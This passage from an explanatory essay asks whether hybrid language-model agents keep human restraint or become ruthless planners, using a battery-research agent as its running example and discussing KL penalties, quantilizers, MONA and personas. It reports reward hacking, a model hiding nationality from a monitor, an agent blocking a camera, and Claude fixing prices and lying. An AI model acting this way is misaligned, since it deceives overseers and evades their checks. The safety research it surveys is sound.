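# Do hybrid language-model agents keep human restraint or gain ruthless planning?

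## Hybrid agents and the two forecasts about them

Most current AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are built around a language model, a program that learns to predict text. In a hybrid agent, the language model first learns from human writing, and developers then add training by reward, planning, and learning that continues after release. AI safety researchers disagree about how such agents will behave once these additions grow strong. Some expect what the model learned from human writing to keep its planning within limits that an ordinary decent person would recognise. Others expect the reward training to override that influence, producing a planner that treats people as resources and can draw on more knowledge than any human schemer.

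Suppose a battery company has a hybrid agent spend a year looking for a better electrolyte, the substance that carries charge between the two ends of a cell. The agent's score is the number of charging cycles that its best cell survives. It reads the literature, proposes mixtures, books time on the test rigs, writes to suppliers and colleagues, and learns from each round of results. After ten months, it predicts the behaviour of electrolytes better than anyone at the company. It could also raise its score quickly by altering the rig's software so that worn cells count as sound, or by reporting a fake safety fault to keep a rival team off the rigs. Most chemists would do neither. The two forecasts differ on whether the agent will also refrain after learning from results for that long.

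### How developers build a hybrid agent

In pretraining, the first stage, developers give the model the opening of a document, have it predict the next word or piece of a word, and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the true continuation more probable. They repeat this across books, code, news and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that the model learns a great deal from this simple exercise. For example, it needs a procedure for multiplying to continue a worked multiplication, and some representation of each character's goals to continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job.

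Pretraining works as imitation because the model's predictions also serve as its actions. If a model predicts that an apology is likely at some point in a conversation, it will apologise there when developers let it write. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher responsible for much of the unfavourable forecast, calls this a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), and thinks that nothing in the human brain works the same way. Pretraining gives the model a human-imitation prior, which is a tendency to do what a person in the text would plausibly do. Because human writing includes both good and dishonest people, developers steer the model towards one persona, or character, usually a helpful assistant. They do this partly through character training, which aims to give the model stable traits and values.

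Next comes reward training, which engineers call reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. The grader may be a panel of people, a second model that has learned their tastes, or an automatic check such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. No one has to show the model how to succeed. Developers often add a penalty for straying from the pretrained model, so that training maximises

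expected reward − β × KL(agent, base model)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's probabilities for its outputs have moved from those of the base model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. A large β keeps the agent close to the imitative base model, while a β of zero leaves only the reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gave the penalty the nickname in its title. If the battery agent altered the rig's software to raise its cycle count, it would be reward-seeking, which means acting to score well with whatever grades the agent, even against what users or developers want.

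Reward training can improve an agent that never looks ahead. Model-based planning adds looking ahead: the agent chooses actions by predicting their results and comparing them. It needs a world model, which predicts what an action will lead to, a search that generates candidate plans, and a value estimate, which rates the situation at the point where prediction stops. For a plan of H steps the calculation has the form

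score = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H + V(final state)

where each r is the reward predicted at that step and V is the estimated worth of where the plan ends. The agent starts on the plan with the highest score and computes again as results come in. In a language-model agent these parts need not be separate programs, because one network can propose plans in its written reasoning, predict how they would turn out and judge between them. An agent that chooses actions for their predicted outcomes is a consequentialist in the sense usual in this field, which has nothing to do with the ethical theory.

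The V term explains much of the worry about planners. The battery agent gains nothing this week from sole control of the test rigs, but that control raises the value of the final state because free rigs help with almost any later experiment. Money, influence and continued operation are useful in the same way. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger expects training on long tasks to favour agents that acquire such things, whatever the task. Hubinger works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

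Bounded planning limits some part of the calculation. The horizon H may be short, or the search may compare only a few plans or stop at one that is good enough. Or the agent may consider only certain plans, such as those the pretrained model rates as plausible for a conscientious chemist. Tampering with the rig earns reward immediately, so a short horizon would not exclude it, and a weak search might still find it. Restricting which plans the agent considers could exclude it, provided that reward training had not already widened that set.

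### Learning on the job

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) broadly defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. For a hybrid agent, this means lasting changes during use, which developers can put in several places. Changes to the context window, the text the model has in front of it at one time, are the shortest-lived. This week's test results, for example, stay there only until the session ends. The agent can also save notes in a memory bank outside the model, in plain language or as compressed lists of numbers, and retrieve them months later. The scaffold is an ordinary program that runs around the model and controls when it is called and with what text. The agent can rewrite this program, for example to put every proposed experiment through a cost check. It can also write itself new tools, such as a script that fits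 curves to data from ageing cells.

The remaining place is the weights, which developers can change by training the model further on the year's records, by prediction or by reward. An agent with enough access could run this training itself. The company Cursor has applied reward training to its coding model Composer using users' real sessions, as often as every five hours. Careless weight updates tend to damage abilities the model already had, which has slowed the adoption of weight updates. They are also much harder to inspect than notes. A supervisor can read a note that one additive fails above 45 degrees, and can delete a note that recommends misleading the rival team, but no one can yet read a change to billions of weights with the same confidence. New weights, like a shared memory bank, can also carry one copy's lesson to every other copy.

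Each of these routes allows drift, a change in the agent's values or conduct as it keeps learning. The agent the company tested in January has changed by October.

How much an agent can learn matters as much as where the learning happens. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) distinguishes keeping track of information from building knowledge. In its thought experiment, a population of geniuses is sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of a hundred years, with a virtual world to live in and no news from outside. By the end, they should have developed new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Open-ended continual learning is learning that keeps producing new fields of knowledge in this way, without new human data. The battery agent needs only a little of it to remember which mixtures failed, but would need a great deal to found a branch of electrochemistry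 that no textbook contains. Byrnes doubts that longer contexts and better notes can ever provide that much. Some of Byrnes's readers replied that an agent might learn to write itself explanations good enough to build on.

### Imitating people and optimising outcomes

Actions chosen at random almost never produce a working battery or a profitable company, so an AI system that produces one must have some way of finding the right actions. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people), Byrnes (2026) argues that in practice there are only two. Either the system imitates people who know what to do, or it is a consequentialist, meaning that it searches for actions that lead to the outcomes it aims at.

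In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge makes a related distinction. A direct optimiser assesses possible actions afresh and picks the best, while an amortised optimiser applies a learned mapping from situations to answers. The two distinctions do not coincide, because a network can learn its mapping from human examples or from millions of rewarded trials. In the second case, the network runs no search when it acts, but outcomes have shaped everything it does, so an agent's behaviour may come from reward even if it does not visibly plan.

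Engineers have combined the methods for years. A commentary on Millidge's essay, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, describes how a planner can start from learned policies, or use a learned value model to discard unpromising branches of its search, as in the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo's designers trained it first on human games and then by reward. It learned from the games which moves strong players favour, but they did not determine its goal, which was to win. A language model's training text, by contrast, is full of people's aims and scruples as well as their skills. The forecasters dispute whether those scruples survive.

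| What the hybrid agent has | Taken from imitating people | Taken from optimising outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What people have written down, in every field at once | What the agent finds out by trial, including things no one has written |
| Goals | Those of a character in the text, as developers refine it | Whatever raises the score |
| Strength of planning | Roughly as far and as hard as people plan | As far as computing power and the accuracy of predictions allow |
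| Ability to keep learning | Study habits and note-taking | Update rules that can keep working without human examples |

In both forecasts, the agent's initial knowledge comes from the imitation column and is already superhuman in breadth. Byrnes estimates that The Pile, a public collection of training text, contains some 2 billion lines of code, which would take a century to read at 24 hours a day. The forecasts differ on the other rows.

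### The favourable forecast

On the favourable view, the agent keeps its goals human-like and its planning within bounds, even as it becomes more skilled than any person. The battery agent then leaves the rig's software alone for much the same reason a chemist would.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, base their optimism on the agents' architecture. The agents they describe call a language model repeatedly for different mental tasks and store their goals in ordinary language that people can read. People can predict how such agents will behave using folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people through their beliefs and desires. The argument is good for an agent whose goals stay in that text, but weaker for one whose weights change every month, because reward training can alter how the agent acts on a goal without changing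 the sentence that states it.

Marks and colleagues instead place the restraint inside the model. They suggest that if later training mostly selects and refines a human-like character, the agent's goal-directed behaviour may remain that character's. They consider this plausible but leave open whether it will survive far heavier reward training. A commenter on Hubinger's essay makes the boldest version of the claim. The commenter grants that selection on long tasks will make agents "more optimizer-y", but expects this effect to be too weak to overcome the combined influence of the large share of decent characters in what the model has learned, the example of earlier well-behaved models, probes of the model's internal activity, and monitoring of its written reasoning. Probes and monitoring are external safeguards, so an agent that behaved well only because of them would support a weaker claim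 than that agents keep human restraint.

Other support comes from doubts about the classic argument for alarm, that almost any goal leads a capable agent to gather power and resist being switched off. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* cites 2024 work by J. Dmitri Gallow of the University of Southern California, who found "grains of truth" in that argument but thought the claim that it makes catastrophe the default was vastly overstated.

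### The unfavourable forecast

Work by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter suggests that the safety of pretraining does not simply carry over to agents that developers build on top of it. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* argues that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. With Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Cohen and Hutter then studied agents trained by reward and restrained by a KL penalty, which discourages the agent from departing from an imitator's behavior. They proved that if the imitator is an ideal statistical predictor of a trusted person, the penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent. The systems of 2024 were too weak to show the exact failure, but an experiment with a reward-trained language model gave some sign that the result matters in practice.

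Byrnes goes further and thinks that algorithms that maximise an objective produce ruthlessness unless someone finds a way to prevent it, which he does not think anyone has. On this view, a battery agent with superhuman knowledge would predict its colleagues' behaviour as it predicts that of its electrolytes, and would be courteous to them only as long as this got it time on the rigs.

Byrnes accepts that the language models of early 2026 are mostly not ruthless, and he credits imitation for this. He expects superintelligence to come from a different design, brain-like AGI, meaning a general AI that works by the brain's main algorithms. He takes these to be a form of reward learning combined with model-based planning. His forecast for hybrid agents applies if someone gets language models to go far beyond human data. He thinks that only full-scale consequentialism could do that, and that ruthlessness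 would come with it. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* also takes the doubtful side, from within the debate about personas.

Hubinger's view falls between the two forecasts. He thinks that small amounts of reward training draw out a character already present in the model, but that enough of it on long tasks is likely to create coherent agents with goals of their own. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophic problems at 20 to 25 percent from long-task reward training, 10 to 15 percent from accidentally selecting bad personas, and 5 to 10 percent from pretraining alone. By late 2025 he had lowered the pretraining figure to 1 to 5 percent. Long-task training still worried him most, and he thought developers had not yet done enough of it to test his prediction.

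### Three questions that divide them

If imitation supplies nearly all of a hybrid agent's abilities, reward has had little chance to build anything new. How much imitation supplies depends on how one counts. Byrnes gives a partly invented example in which a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training on ratings, and 30 percent after reward training on problems with checkable answers. Measured in powers of ten, pretraining accounts for 47 of about 49.5, or 95 percent of the improvement. A customer would give the later stages more credit, because they raise the success rate from 0.1 percent to 30 percent. Byrnes takes numbers like these to mean that imitation supplies most of the ability, but he warned in 2025 that this could cease to be true as reward training grew.

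An agent's abilities and goals can have different sources, as AlphaGo's did. The reverse of AlphaGo's combination is also conceivable, with reward sharpening the skills of an agent whose aims remain those of a human-like character. People too are consequentialists of a sort, as one of Byrnes's readers objected, but their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. It is unclear whether imitation can give an agent a working substitute for those instincts. Good conduct alone will not settle this, because a battery agent that doesn't tamper with the rig may be honest or may expect an audit.

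A hybrid agent that fits the favourable description might fit the unfavourable one months later, as it continues to learn. Byrnes expects the influence of pretraining to fade as an agent accumulates knowledge that it selected by results. This would happen slowly in an agent that only saves notes and faster in one that retrains its weights on its own scores. Developers could also repeat character training during this process, and no principle determines in advance which of the two influences would prevail.

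A hybrid agent could also be restrained in some situations and ruthless in others. The battery agent could be scrupulous with its colleagues and still game the cycle count, or be honest on most days and deceitful on a few. Ruthless behaviour can even come from the agent's human-like side. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations when it ran a simulated business under instructions to maximise profit. It may have learned this from reward training or from the many people in its training text who have done the same.

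## The argument that human imitation keeps planning within bounds

An agent carries out a harmful plan only if something suggests the plan and nothing then rejects it. The favourable forecast is based on the pretrained network doing most of the suggesting and rejecting in a hybrid agent. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* illustrates how this could work, although its author expects the approach to fail for superintelligence. A robot with a friendly persona is making coffee, and a baby is between it and the machine. The persona is unlikely to think of kicking the baby out of the way. If it did think of it, it would predict the result (coffee made, baby kicked) and choose something else.

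Suppose the battery agent lists options as a conscientious chemist would, proposing to alter the rig's software in one planning session out of a thousand, and accepts such a proposal one time in a thousand. It would then tamper in about one session in a million. This estimate assumes that the two failures are independent, which is doubtful when one network both proposes and judges the options. Reward training that made the character slightly more willing to cheat would make it suggest tampering more often and object less. If both rates rose to one in ten, the agent would tamper in one session out of a hundred.

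So the favourable case holds only if imitating people is safe to begin with, later training settles on a decent character, that character does the planning, and the pressure of reward does not push the agent too far from it.

### Why imitation alone is probably safe

Cohen and Hutter defend the premise that imitating humans keeps an AI system's planning within bounds. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and imitation training pushes a system towards being indistinguishable from the people it copies.

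Cohen and Hutter then answer six opposing arguments, most of which describe some planner inside the imitator that takes over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, has argued that a system able to simulate people's means-end reasoning must contain such reasoning, and that this reasoning will lead to the conclusion that controlling humans is the best means to most ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting people requires only the human kind of planning, which is fairly good and a bit lazy. They add that a planning subroutine produces only an intermediate result. It might work out which emails would get a batch of computers manufactured, but nothing in the imitator sends the emails.

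David Krueger argues that "do X optimally" is simpler than "do X as a human would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations may learn the optimal version. The reply is that the learner has to explain all of its data, and even people's most painstaking work is easy to distinguish from seizing the world's resources to ensure X. Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that comes to believe it is writing the origin story of a superintelligence and continues it to its grim end. Cohen and Hutter point out that the human author being imitated does not know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation would not contain a working plan.

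These replies are persuasive for imitators, but some of them weaken once developers add reward and tools. For example, a hybrid agent's scaffold does send emails. Cohen and Hutter themselves say that a reinforcement learner could work out what people want and still not act on it, because it chooses actions to maximise reward.

Developers add reward anyway because imitation limits how capable a model can become. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to believe that a purely imitative model would become more capable than the people it imitates. It proposes asking a predictive model for the work of people who do not exist yet but might under some stated condition. That work could be better than what existing people produce, but only as good as some conceivable human could make it.

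### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues set out the persona selection model, the hypothesis that later training mainly picks out and refines one of the many characters a network learned to simulate in pretraining. They call this character the Assistant and expect the finished model to behave largely as it would. If the hypothesis is right, training on a response to a prompt should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way.

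This explains some odd results. Researchers trained models to slip security holes into simple pieces of code, and the models began to produce statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. The code mentions neither, but someone who quietly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. When the researchers reworded the prompts to ask for insecure code, the broad malice did not appear, although the training examples were otherwise much the same. A character who writes insecure code on request is only following instructions. Marks and colleagues also cite work on the internals of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which found a feature that is more active in the malicious versions. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and turning it up or down changes how badly the model behaves.

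Marks and colleagues argue that training tends to reuse a character rather than build a new planner, because the pretrained network already contains flexible machinery for representing agents with all sorts of goals, and adapting it is easier than starting again. Evolution similarly adapted one forelimb into wings, flippers and hands. If this is right, the battery agent plans with machinery that it learned from people, and probably inherits some of their limits and scruples. But reward training can build a planner without any human material. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without studying human games.

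Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an agent's behaviour the Assistant accounts for, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien creature that wears the character as a mask and could take it off. In between, a network trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored. It would then be pursuing engagement even though none of its characters wanted that. A battery agent could likewise write to colleagues as a scrupulous person and write rig software as a more careless one. Each character would look human to an inspector, even though the network switched between them to raise its score.

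One of their experiments shows how hard it is to tell these views apart. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a probability exercise, which the Assistant likes, and a script for poisoning a city's water supply, which it does not. The model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote the result that led to the exercise 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model typically rated the two outcomes about equally likely. So the Assistant's preferences affect text that is supposed to be the user's. The network may have taken on those preferences as its own, or the character's traits may have leaked into everything the network writes.

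Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier reward training would create more opportunity for goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no character. They also say that reward training and other post-training grew a great deal during 2025 without making the hypothesis seem less useful, though this is an impression, not a measurement. They think the hypothesis is most likely to fail when developers train agents in settings far from anything people write about, such as reading raw industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories directly. A battery agent that learns from millions of voltage curves is a partial example. Experiments on personas under reward training, discussed later, test the point more directly.

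### Goals in plain language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument relies on a language agent's goal being stored as a sentence outside the network. Many failures of older reward-trained systems came from translating what people wanted into a formula. One team wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. A language agent told to put the red brick on the blue one would know that flipping it does not count. The same common sense helps an agent distinguish means from ends. Systems trained by reward to open chests with keys went on collecting keys they had no use for, whereas a language agent that understands what keys are for would stop when it had enough.

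The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimates imply about a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI if general AI arrives. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lowered several of the component probabilities to reflect the safety benefits they attribute to language agents, and got about 0.05 percent, or 1.9 percent with more cautious reductions.

These figures depend on a design that developers have since moved away from. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed that the model's weights would stay fixed while the agent worked, and that nobody would tell the model that its outputs were steering an agent. Any long-term scheme would then have to go into the agent's memory, where people could read it. The battery agent retrains on its own results and edits its own scaffold, so neither assumption holds for it. They also foresaw that language agents might do worse than reward-trained ones on tasks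 that take know-how or experiment, and that investment would follow performance. They suggested confining reward training to modules for narrow skills, but developers of hybrid agents apply it to the language model itself.

A supervisor can still use a written goal as a standard, for example by comparing the instruction "find an electrolyte that lasts longer" with a log of changes to the rig's software. But to control how hard the network searches, developers need some limit on the optimisation itself.

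### How far reward can raise the odds of a harmful plan

The usual limit is the KL penalty, and its effect can be worked out exactly. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to plan x, and let r(x) be the plan's reward. Training looks for new probabilities π(x) that maximise

Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log[π(x)/π₀(x)]

while still adding up to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one plan to another gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to π(x) must equal the same constant λ for every plan:

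r(x) − β log[π(x)/π₀(x)] − β = λ

Solving for π(x) gives

π(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, reach the same formula with β absorbed into the reward. They read it as an update on evidence, with the pretrained model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

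The formula only partly supports the favourable forecast. If the pretrained model gives a plan zero probability, the plan stays at zero however high its reward. Every other plan has its probability multiplied by exp(r/β), which has no upper limit.

In the battery example, the chance of tampering was one in a million. If tampering earns 10β more reward than any honest plan, and the honest plans all earn about the same, its weight relative to theirs is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Tampering then has a weight of 0.022 against roughly 1 for everything else, so its probability is 0.022/1.022, or about 2 percent. With an advantage of 13.8β the agent would tamper half the time, and with 20β it would almost always tamper. A stricter β lowers all of these probabilities, but it also limits the useful improvements that the company is paying for.

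Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent with a built-in limit on how hard it optimises. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The agent starts with a probability distribution over actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random from those in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.01, the battery agent picks from the best 1% of what a chemist might do.

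Discarding everything outside the top fraction scales up what remains by at most 1/q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this as a lemma: no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now let c(x) be any cost that is never negative, including costs that nobody thought to write down. Multiplying both sides of the lemma by c(x) and adding up over all actions gives Taylor's bound:

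expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base policy

For q = 0.01 the factor is 100, so the probability of the one-in-a-million plan is at most one in 10,000, whether its reward exceeds that of honesty by 10β or by 10,000β.

The table shows what this means for an agent that does 10,000 separate tasks, each offering the same temptation.

| Policy | Harmful plan on one task | Expected number in 10,000 tasks | Chance of at least one |
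|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model alone | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | at most 1 in 10,000 | at most 1 | at most 63% |
| KL penalty, advantage of 10β | about 2% | about 215 | practically certain |

The quantilizer is far safer than the KL penalty here, but a 63 percent chance is still too high if one occurrence would be irreversible. To keep the chance over 10,000 tasks below 1 percent, the base policy would have to choose the harmful plan no more than once in a hundred million tasks. If the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately, a harmful three-step sequence can become a million times (100³) as likely. Ranking complete plans avoids this compounding, but the agent must then commit to a whole plan before it sees any results. MIRI reports Taylor's own finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

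There is little practical evidence so far. Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games with deliberately faulty rewards, such as a pinball game where a player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximised the faulty reward exploited it in all three games, and quantilizers scored better than those agents on the true measure. But quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only with a hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. Carey also showed that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how far an action's true worth can exceed its score. That condition fits the battery agent's temptation to tamper, since a tampered cell looks better than it is.

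### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Another approach shortens the horizon. Ordinary reward training credits an action with everything that follows from it, so it can teach an agent to spend weeks setting up a payoff. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method from Google DeepMind whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It changes what the agent gets credit for:

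ordinary training: reward now + all later rewards

MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval of this step

The overseer judges how useful the step looks for the future, without seeing how it turns out. Suppose the battery agent files a fake safety report that keeps a rival team off the rigs. Ordinary training would strengthen that behavior once the extra rig time produced better cells. MONA would strengthen it only if the overseer thought filing the report was a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the method removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer.

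The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on the training reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

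In the second setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model stopped triggering the monitor but still conveyed nationality through the tone of its summary and used it to decide. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. Under MONA, the model reached roughly the best score possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality on the form did not affect its decisions. Both agents received the same reward at each step, so the difference came from how far back through the steps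 each reward was credited.

The third setting was a small grid world where the agent had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. With a short horizon, the agent pushed in one block. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera with one block so that it could score with both.

These results suggest that long horizons cause some of the worst behaviour, and that developers can remove part of the cause without being able to spot the behaviour. But the protection is easy to lose. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, the hidden nationality signals returned. Approval has to depend on whether a plan looks sensible to the overseer, which limits how original the plan can be. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to expert players until they saw how the game went, and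 MONA would have had trouble teaching it. A battery company using MONA would have the same trouble finding an electrolyte that no chemist would have tried.

MONA also does nothing about single-step cheating, such as tampering with the rig's software, unless the overseer recognises it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a character of its own might pursue long schemes that its reward training never encouraged. The method therefore cannot replace a decent persona, but it removes one pressure that might corrupt such a persona. Farquhar's team advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes were still easy enough to find and fix.

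### When the imitator has never seen the situation

π₀ is a model's estimate of how likely a decent chemist is to take an action, but the calculations for the KL penalty and the quantilizer treat it as the true probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that the difference between the estimate and the true probability can undo the protection.

Suppose that a trusted chemist would never fake a safety report, but the imitator, having learned from a limited number of chemists, gives it a one-in-a-million chance. The imitator is still an excellent copy by any ordinary test. An agent that matches the imitator exactly has a KL penalty of zero, but its KL divergence from the chemist is infinite because it sometimes does what the chemist never does. Optimizing for reward can then increase a probability that should have been zero. The quantilizer has the same problem, since its bound is a multiple of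 the imitator's expected cost, not the chemist's.

The error should be largest in new situations. A careful predictor that has never seen people respond to some event E cannot rule out that they will behave normally until E and then pursue maximum reward. Everything it has seen fits that hypothesis just as well as the ordinary one. The hypothesis loses credibility only because it is more complicated to state, and "maximise this reward" is short. Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about an ideal predictor. After an unprecedented event, there is a policy with nearly the maximum reward whose KL divergence from the imitator, measured in bits, is at most about

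K(U) + K(E) + K(v) + d

Here K is the length of the shortest computer program that specifies something, U is the agent's utility function, v is a number that encodes the target reward level, and d is a small constant. The amount of training data does not appear in the formula. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and it provably does this extremely slowly.

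For the battery agent, the event could be as ordinary as a new type of test rig arriving. The imitator has no examples of how chemists behave around the rig, so it allows many kinds of behaviour, and reward determines which one the agent chooses.

Their experiment used Mixtral, an open-weight language model, to simulate a conversation between a teacher and a student. The base model wrote the student's lines. An agent wrote the teacher's lines and was trained with rewards for positive-sounding student replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half marks. With a total KL budget of 20 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural) for a conversation of 256 tokens, or word pieces, the agent learned to say nothing, which led to empty replies and repeated half marks. Switching to silence at the start used much of the budget, but each further silence used almost none. With 10 nats,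 the agent adopted the same strategy less completely. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the base model's teaching in 89 percent of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85 percent with the 10-nat agent.

A 10-nat budget is roughly enough to make a 1-in-22,000 behaviour routine. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. They conclude that the agent was further from real people than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts. They also found that the silence was no rarer in longer conversations, so a budget that looks strict per word can be loose over a whole task.

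This is a problem for anyone relying on a KL penalty to keep planning within bounds, but it does not settle the dispute about personas. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that counts behaviour as simple if a short program can produce it. In a pretrained network, human-like behaviour may be easier to reach than inhuman planning. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* makes much the same point when explaining why personas work as well as they do now. The experiment also involved a very simple pattern, mutual silence, so it does not show that a ruthless year-long plan would be equally easy to reach.

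As a remedy, they also propose making the imitator pessimistic. It considers every still-plausible model of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, an action that the chemist would never take gets a probability of zero, and the KL formula keeps it at zero. Requests for help become rare over time. However, the method can't be computed as defined, and in 2024 they knew of no practical approximation that they would trust where mistakes could be catastrophic.

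### No text shows a benevolent superintelligence

In the bearish essay, the author grants that the persona selection model is roughly true but argues that it fails anyway. Pretraining text contains many kind people but no kind superintelligence. As reward training makes the agent far more capable than anyone in the text, the network has to extrapolate what its character would want. The author illustrates this with nonsense words, asking what a very virtuous Claude would think of "plorking humanity's greenge". A superintelligence would face choices involving concepts no person has, and the character has no opinion about those.

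People also meet new concepts, and their values change as they grow. But the author argues that human values change through a particular process, which AI training does not copy. Rewarding an AI for solving programming and maths problems is a different process, so the AI's values will probably end up different from a person's.

Several readers disagreed. One argued that the motives strengthened throughout training should mostly persist, and that a model would not suddenly realize it was superintelligent and start guessing how superintelligences behave. If a powerful AI did turn on people, this reader thought, the most likely reason would be that training had rewarded appearing virtuous from the start. This argument is good against the idea of a sudden break but weaker against gradual change, because steps that each seem to preserve the model's character can add up to a different one.

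Marks and colleagues suggest that developers write the missing examples and add them to the training data. These would be stories about AI systems that behave admirably, including in ways few human characters do, such as being comfortable with being switched off. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI in the pretraining text led to better-behaved assistants. But Cohen and Hutter's reply to the story of the fictional superintelligence also weakens this proposal. If human authors cannot write a working plan to take over the world, they also cannot describe how a benevolent superintelligence would handle problems that no human understands. Such stories can teach an attitude, which may be enough for some decisions but not for others.

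Other readers would avoid the problem by stopping at AI systems about as capable as human safety researchers. They argued that such systems need only personas that are already common in the training text, and could do much of the work of making their successors safe. One reader added that these systems might refuse to build a successor they could not make safe. The author expected developers to retrain any model that refused to work, and thought that a model's drive to write code for its maker would outlast most of its other traits.

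The most technical reply is that a reward-trained agent is like an ordinary persona that has been lucky. If training only teaches the agent to try first what its persona would eventually have tried anyway, the added danger is limited by how much selection the training applied. By the earlier arithmetic, making a one-in-a-million plan the agent's usual choice takes about 14 nats of selection, which is within the silent teacher's budget of 20. The reply also covers only plans that the original persona could have produced. After ten months of experiments, the battery agent will choose among plans based on its own discoveries, which dilute whatever it learned from people.

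## The argument that open-ended learning hands control to the reward

An agent that has a decent character when it is released could still learn its way out of it. Byrnes makes the fullest case for this in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that runs a company for years or invents new sciences on its own is not choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones.
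2. In practice only two things can explain it: imitating people who know what to do, or consequentialist search.
3. Imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people have already worked out.
4. So a system that does go far beyond it must rely on consequentialist search.
5. Consequentialist search is ruthless unless designers build in something to prevent this, and nobody yet knows what to build.
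6. So any such system will be ruthless by default.

Steps 4 and 6 follow from the others, and step 1 is hard to dispute, so critics have to attack step 2, 3 or 5.

Byrnes applies this conclusion to hybrid agents as well as to the brain-like designs he expects to achieve open-ended learning first. He sees a quadrillion-dollar market for AI that can work things out unaided. He thinks developers will keep trying until they build it, so keeping current agents purely imitative would only delay the problem. He calls an agent ruthless if it cares about others only as means to its ends. A person who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies is not ruthless in this sense, and Byrnes adds that an AI could also treat people terribly without being ruthless.

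### From "it is bad to lie" to "it is bad to be caught"

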